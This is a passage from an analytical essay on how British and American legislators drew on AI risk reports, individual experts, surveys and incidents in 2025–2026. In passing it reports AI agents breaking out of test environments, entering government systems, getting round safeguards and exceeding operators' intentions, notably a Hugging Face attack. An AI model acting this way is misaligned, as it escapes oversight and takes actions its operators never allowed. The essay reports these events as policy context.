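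The obvious objection to the AI reports is that some of their figures have gone out of date within months. This counts more against copying the IPCC's slow timetable, which neither AI body has done, than against having an assessment. The Trump administration objects on different grounds, rejecting any move by international bodies towards global governance of AI. A panel that only summarises research does not, strictly speaking, govern anything, but the ozone assessments helped bring about binding controls, so a government that wants no controls has some reason to object to such a panel.

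The hardest choice is whether governments should approve the text. Approval would let a witness say that the United States and China had accepted a sentence, which would greatly strengthen the testimony, but it would also give either government a chance to remove that sentence. Given current relations between the two countries, an approved summary on AI would probably contain little that a legislator didn't already know. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a 2024 paper by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University, proposed that the UN lead a broad assessment while independent scientists wrote a separate report on the risks of advanced AI. That is roughly the current arrangement, and it seems the better choice for now, provided that the two groups no longer have the same chair, since the main reason to have two reports is that one group can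 catch the other's mistakes.

### What a witness may say

Governments nominated advisers for the International AI Safety Report, the advisers commented on a draft, and the writers decided what to do with the comments. No government agreed to the report's contents, so a witness who said "thirty governments agree" would be overstating its support. The number is also out of date, since the second edition names 29 countries. The nearest thing to official support is the forewords by ministers, from Britain and France in 2025 and from Britain and India in 2026.

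A witness can accurately say that more than 30 independent experts wrote the 2026 report, and that nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN gave technical feedback. This is already a strong claim, because specialists from China, India, Saudi Arabia and the EU had the chance to point out errors before publication.

A witness citing the UN panel can correctly say that a panel of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly reported a broad consensus. It would be wrong to say "the UN has found", because the preliminary report does not represent the UN's views and the UN does not review the panel's findings. It would also be wrong to say "all 40 experts agree". If the finding comes from a brief marked "advance unedited version", the witness should also say so and give the date.

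A witness could tell the committee that, according to the February 2026 safety report, AI progress by 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate, and that the report's summary does not rank the three. Some member will then ask which one the witness expects. The witness can answer, but only as a personal opinion that starts with "I believe".

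## Who speaks to legislators about AI, and how far experts agree

Witnesses on AI mostly give their own views. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) is typical. He forecast AI progress at OpenAI until he resigned, partly because he had lost confidence in the company. On 30 September 2026 he told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies could automate their own research any year now. "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028," he said. The summary of the International AI Safety Report contains no such figure.

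### Where the safety report turns up

On 29 January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, sent the first edition of the safety report to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) began his covering letter with the government's plan to use AI to speed up economic growth, and presented safety as something that would let the country benefit from AI.

A committee witness later used the report against the government, complaining in evidence on the UK Parliament website that ministers had no plans to address the risks "comprehensively set out in their own International AI Safety Report". Independent experts wrote the report, so it is not really the government's own. But the phrase was effective because the report's secretariat comes mostly from a government institute, so ministers cannot easily dismiss it.

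The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for peers, also drew on the 2025 edition of the safety report to explain how people could lose control of AI. California's *Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts, used the safety report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. Legislators then referred to the group's recommendations in the findings of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. This is probably the safety report's most consequential use in an American legislature, although the law doesn't mention the safety report by name.

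In debates, members more often quoted people. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, quoted Yoshua Bengio as saying that if people build AI that is smarter than us, competes with us and does not share our aims, "we're basically cooked" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Mohamed did not mention the report that Bengio chairs. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who puts the existential threat at more than 50%.

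The Lords held a similar debate on 8 January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron had requested it after a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. None of the first eight speakers cited the safety report (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2026). They relied on MI5, Hinton and executives of the AI company Anthropic. According to Fairfax, Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–25%.

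Both opening speakers thanked campaigners for their help. Mohamed named two people from PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, and Fairfax named ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). Campaigners looking for a memorable line will prefer Hinton's "more than 50%" to a panel's "may". The AI reports do not give a probability of catastrophe, so anyone who wants one has to quote an individual or a survey.

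Members do quote institutions when the wording is strong enough. In late January 2026 peers twice quoted a sentence from a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which warned that unintended behaviour by AI could, in a worst case, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The first time, according to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that the government takes the institute's research very seriously. Three days later, according to Parallel Parliament, another peer quoted the sentence alongside a warning from Anthropic's chief executive.

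By June, a peer's list of those calling for action included the Pope, the Archbishop of Canterbury, the head of MI5, Anthropic's founders and military chiefs, according to Parallel Parliament. It did not include a scientific panel.

### What a Commons committee relied on

The British Parliament's most detailed response to the events of 2026 came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, an 11-member, cross-party group led by Liam Byrne, a Labour MP. The committee announced its inquiry in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), after "another week" of whistleblower testimony, resignations and warnings from security officials. The announcement mentions neither of the AI reports.

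The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists four witnesses on the first panel on 13 October: Kokotajlo, who had testified in Washington two weeks earlier; the researcher Aengus Lynch; Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards; and Geoffrey Irving, who had recently left the AI Security Institute. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed, and then officials, including the institute's director. No one represented the safety report or the UN AI panel.

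A hearing allows testimony to be challenged immediately, which a printed report does not. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left, and the committee then put their evidence to the companies, which could contradict it. But these witnesses had a particular experience of two companies, and they were unlikely to include researchers who see little danger in AI, since such researchers rarely resign in protest. As at the climate hearings, the choice of witnesses strongly influenced the range of expert opinion that members heard.

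The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), four weeks later and published it on 18 November. The report identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting, of government powers to examine models and of protection for whistleblowers. In the summary, the committee cites the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments, entered government systems and got round safeguards, to support its case for action.

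In its opening paragraphs, the committee supported its claims about AI's benefits with OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. But it cited only witnesses' answers for its central claim about danger, that frontier AI is advancing faster than people can manage its risks. Judging by their low question numbers, most of these answers probably came from the first panel. A further paragraph draws on a speech by the head of MI5 about rogue actors' interest in AI.

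The committee could have cited the UN panel for the central claim too. The panel had written in July that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks might lead to catastrophe. Citing it would have made the claim harder to dismiss as the opinion of disaffected former employees.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a committee of MPs something closer to an assessment when he read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham then set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

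Burnham read the doubts aloud along with the warning, and the warning still supported his case. But the letter may not have changed his policy. He said he had taken considerable advice and talked to the AI companies and other leaders, so the principles probably existed before the letter arrived. The institute is also a national body rather than an international panel. In 1976, a national academy had more influence on ozone policy in America than in Europe, and a government may listen more readily to its own scientists.

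### Sanders's briefing and Bengio's speech

Senator Bernie Sanders chose well-known individuals to speak at a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) lists Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as the three speakers for the hour. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has long called for more caution in developing AI. Cotra had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody from the large AI companies was due to speak.

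Cotra was the most useful choice for senators who wanted evidence, because she could tell them what the agents had done. She had also written that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and another investigator could accept all her facts and still disagree with it. All three speakers on the panel were worried, so senators had little chance of hearing such a disagreement. The briefing was private, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone mentioned the AI reports.

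A week later, on 23 September, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. The Council is not a legislature, but the speech shows how far he goes beyond the reports when he speaks for himself. He compared the world to a car speeding into dense fog, with his children and grandson beside him. He wanted compulsory liability insurance, and he wanted developers to prove to independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as to deploy.

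Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". Two days earlier, the UN panel he co-chairs had published a brief that gave no estimate of when a severe loss of control might happen. Bengio did acknowledge that the future is uncertain and debated, and "dangers" can include cyberattacks that are already happening. Even so, a diplomat who knew he was co-chair could easily have taken "imminent" for the panel's conclusion.

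Bengio also said that many independent experts had validated the accounts of AI agents misbehaving, but he named neither the panel nor the safety report. He may have wanted to keep his advocacy separate from work that is supposed to be neutral, which would protect the reports from the charge that they exist to support his proposals. But because he left them out, the speech gave sceptical governments only his word to rely on when he answered the suspicion that the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt.

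### Incidents or reports?

Congress at first responded very little to the July attack on Hugging Face. Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026), published on 4 September, found that 20 representatives had signed a letter asking for hearings but that no committee seemed to be preparing any. The Senate was in recess, and the midterm elections were close.

Within a week, on 10 September, International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) covered a Senate investigation of OpenAI. The same day, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The subcommittee that heard Kokotajlo met before the end of the month. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reported that its members questioned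 AI researchers, legal scholars and cybersecurity experts about rogue agents and developers' liability.

Individuals helped turn the incident into a political issue. Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI after posts about the attack by Cotra and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went viral. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that other senators demanded rules after Anthropic researchers spoke out, and that OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders to demand binding standards. They based their argument on the summer's incidents and on whistleblowers, and cited neither AI report.

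In her House of Commons letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough after the Hugging Face attack. Three days later, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) about several cases in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. He also cited the AI Security Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Combining the two was a good use of evidence, because the cases showed that agents could misbehave and the tests showed how quickly they were becoming more capable.

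There is no sign of comparable activity after the safety report's second edition in February 2026 or the UN panel's first report in July. The incidents therefore probably influenced legislators more than either report did. The UN panel published its brief on the attack on 21 September, which was fast for an assessment but 11 days after news of the Senate investigation.

The reports are still useful. The ozone hole made CFCs an urgent issue, but only the 1985 assessment settled whose figures to believe. The Lords Library may have done something similar on a small scale when it used the safety report to explain to peers how loss of control might come about. Incidents are also a poor guide to dangers that have not yet caused one. A legislature that learned only from the Hugging Face attack would prepare for escaping agents and might neglect biological weapons. So far, the incidents have changed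 the agenda more than the law. The British government had still not brought in its promised legislation on the most powerful models when Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, appeared in October.

The table sets out the texts that best show whether the safety report was in use.

| Date | Text | Main sources for the risk | Use of the safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Kyle's letter to Onwurah | The safety report | For information |
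| 2025 or later | Evidence to a UK committee | The safety report | Proof that ministers neglected known risks |
| Late 2025 or later | House of Lords Library briefing | MI5, the safety report | Background |
| December 2025 | Mohamed's opening speech | Bengio, Hinton and other individuals | None |
| January 2026 | First eight speeches in the Lords debate | MI5, Hinton, company executives | None |
| September 2026 | Onwurah's letter to Narayan | The Hugging Face attack | None |
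| September 2026 | ARI's joint letter to Senate leaders | Incidents, whistleblowers | None |
| November 2026 | Summary and opening paragraphs of *Guardrails for growth* | Incidents, witnesses, MI5 | None |

These cases cannot show how often the report is used. A search for the report's name turns up texts that cite it, while the best-known debates contain whatever sources the speakers preferred, so the two groups should not be combined. Even if the five texts without a citation were a random sample, they would be consistent with nearly half of all such texts citing the report. If a share $q$ of all such texts cited it, the chance of finding no citations in five would be $(1-q)^5$, which stays above 5% until $q$ reaches about 45%.

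The selection also comes mostly from London and Washington and includes nothing from the Canadian or European parliaments. A report is most likely to appear in written evidence, footnotes and staff briefings, which are harder to search than speeches. For instance, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) opens with what members "heard", as parliamentary reports usually do, and such a summary need not name the documents behind the evidence.

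### Agreement on the risk, disagreement on the odds

Legislators may also quote individuals because experts have not agreed on a number. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Mohamed and at least two of the peers quoted it as evidence that experts agree. The signatories agreed that the risk exists and deserves attention. But the statement contains no probability or date, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it. The list of signatures also doesn't show how many experts declined to sign.

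Rough told MPs in the October briefing that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. Some experts doubt that superintelligence is possible. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle said in the January debate that many experts see a great deal of hype in talk of human-level AI.

Surveys have found wide disagreement among AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. On one question, the median estimate of the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, was 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. A witness could therefore have truthfully said either that most respondents considered the outcome unlikely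 or that a large share saw at least a one-in-ten chance of it.

The answers also depended on how the question was framed. Another group of respondents, asked how likely it was that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, gave a median of 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. The forecast dates were even less consistent. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance that they could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Those two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

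Discussion does not necessarily lead experts to agree. In a project published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend weeks on each other's arguments. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. A panel that had to agree on one number would have hidden this disagreement.

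These surveys are out of date because AI has changed so much since 2023. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the institute asked both groups in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming that it happens this century. People can easily leave out that assumption when they quote the date. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that it happens this century, and gives 2050 as the midpoint, thinks there is only a 40% chance that it happens by 2050.

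The two medians are close, but they do not show the spread within each group. Both are far from Kokotajlo's even chance by the end of 2028, partly because he was forecasting the automation of AI research, which could come well before AI outperforms lawyers and accountants. The rest of the difference is real disagreement. The recent record of AI forecasts does not fully support either side.

A legislature can sometimes act without settling the disagreement. Suppose a measure costs $C$ and would remove a fraction $r$ of the probability $p$ of a catastrophe that would cost $L$. On these grounds alone it is worth adopting if

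$$p > \frac{C}{rL}.$$

If the right-hand side is 0.05%, both groups in the 2024 project should support the measure, even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, but if it is 5%, only the worried group should. Compulsory incident reporting costs little, so its figure may well be below 0.05%. A ban on superintelligence, which one British parliamentarian proposed in an article for PoliticsHome, would cost far more if the sceptics are right about the danger, so its supporters have to persuade people that the risk is likely enough to justify a ban, as well as that it exists.
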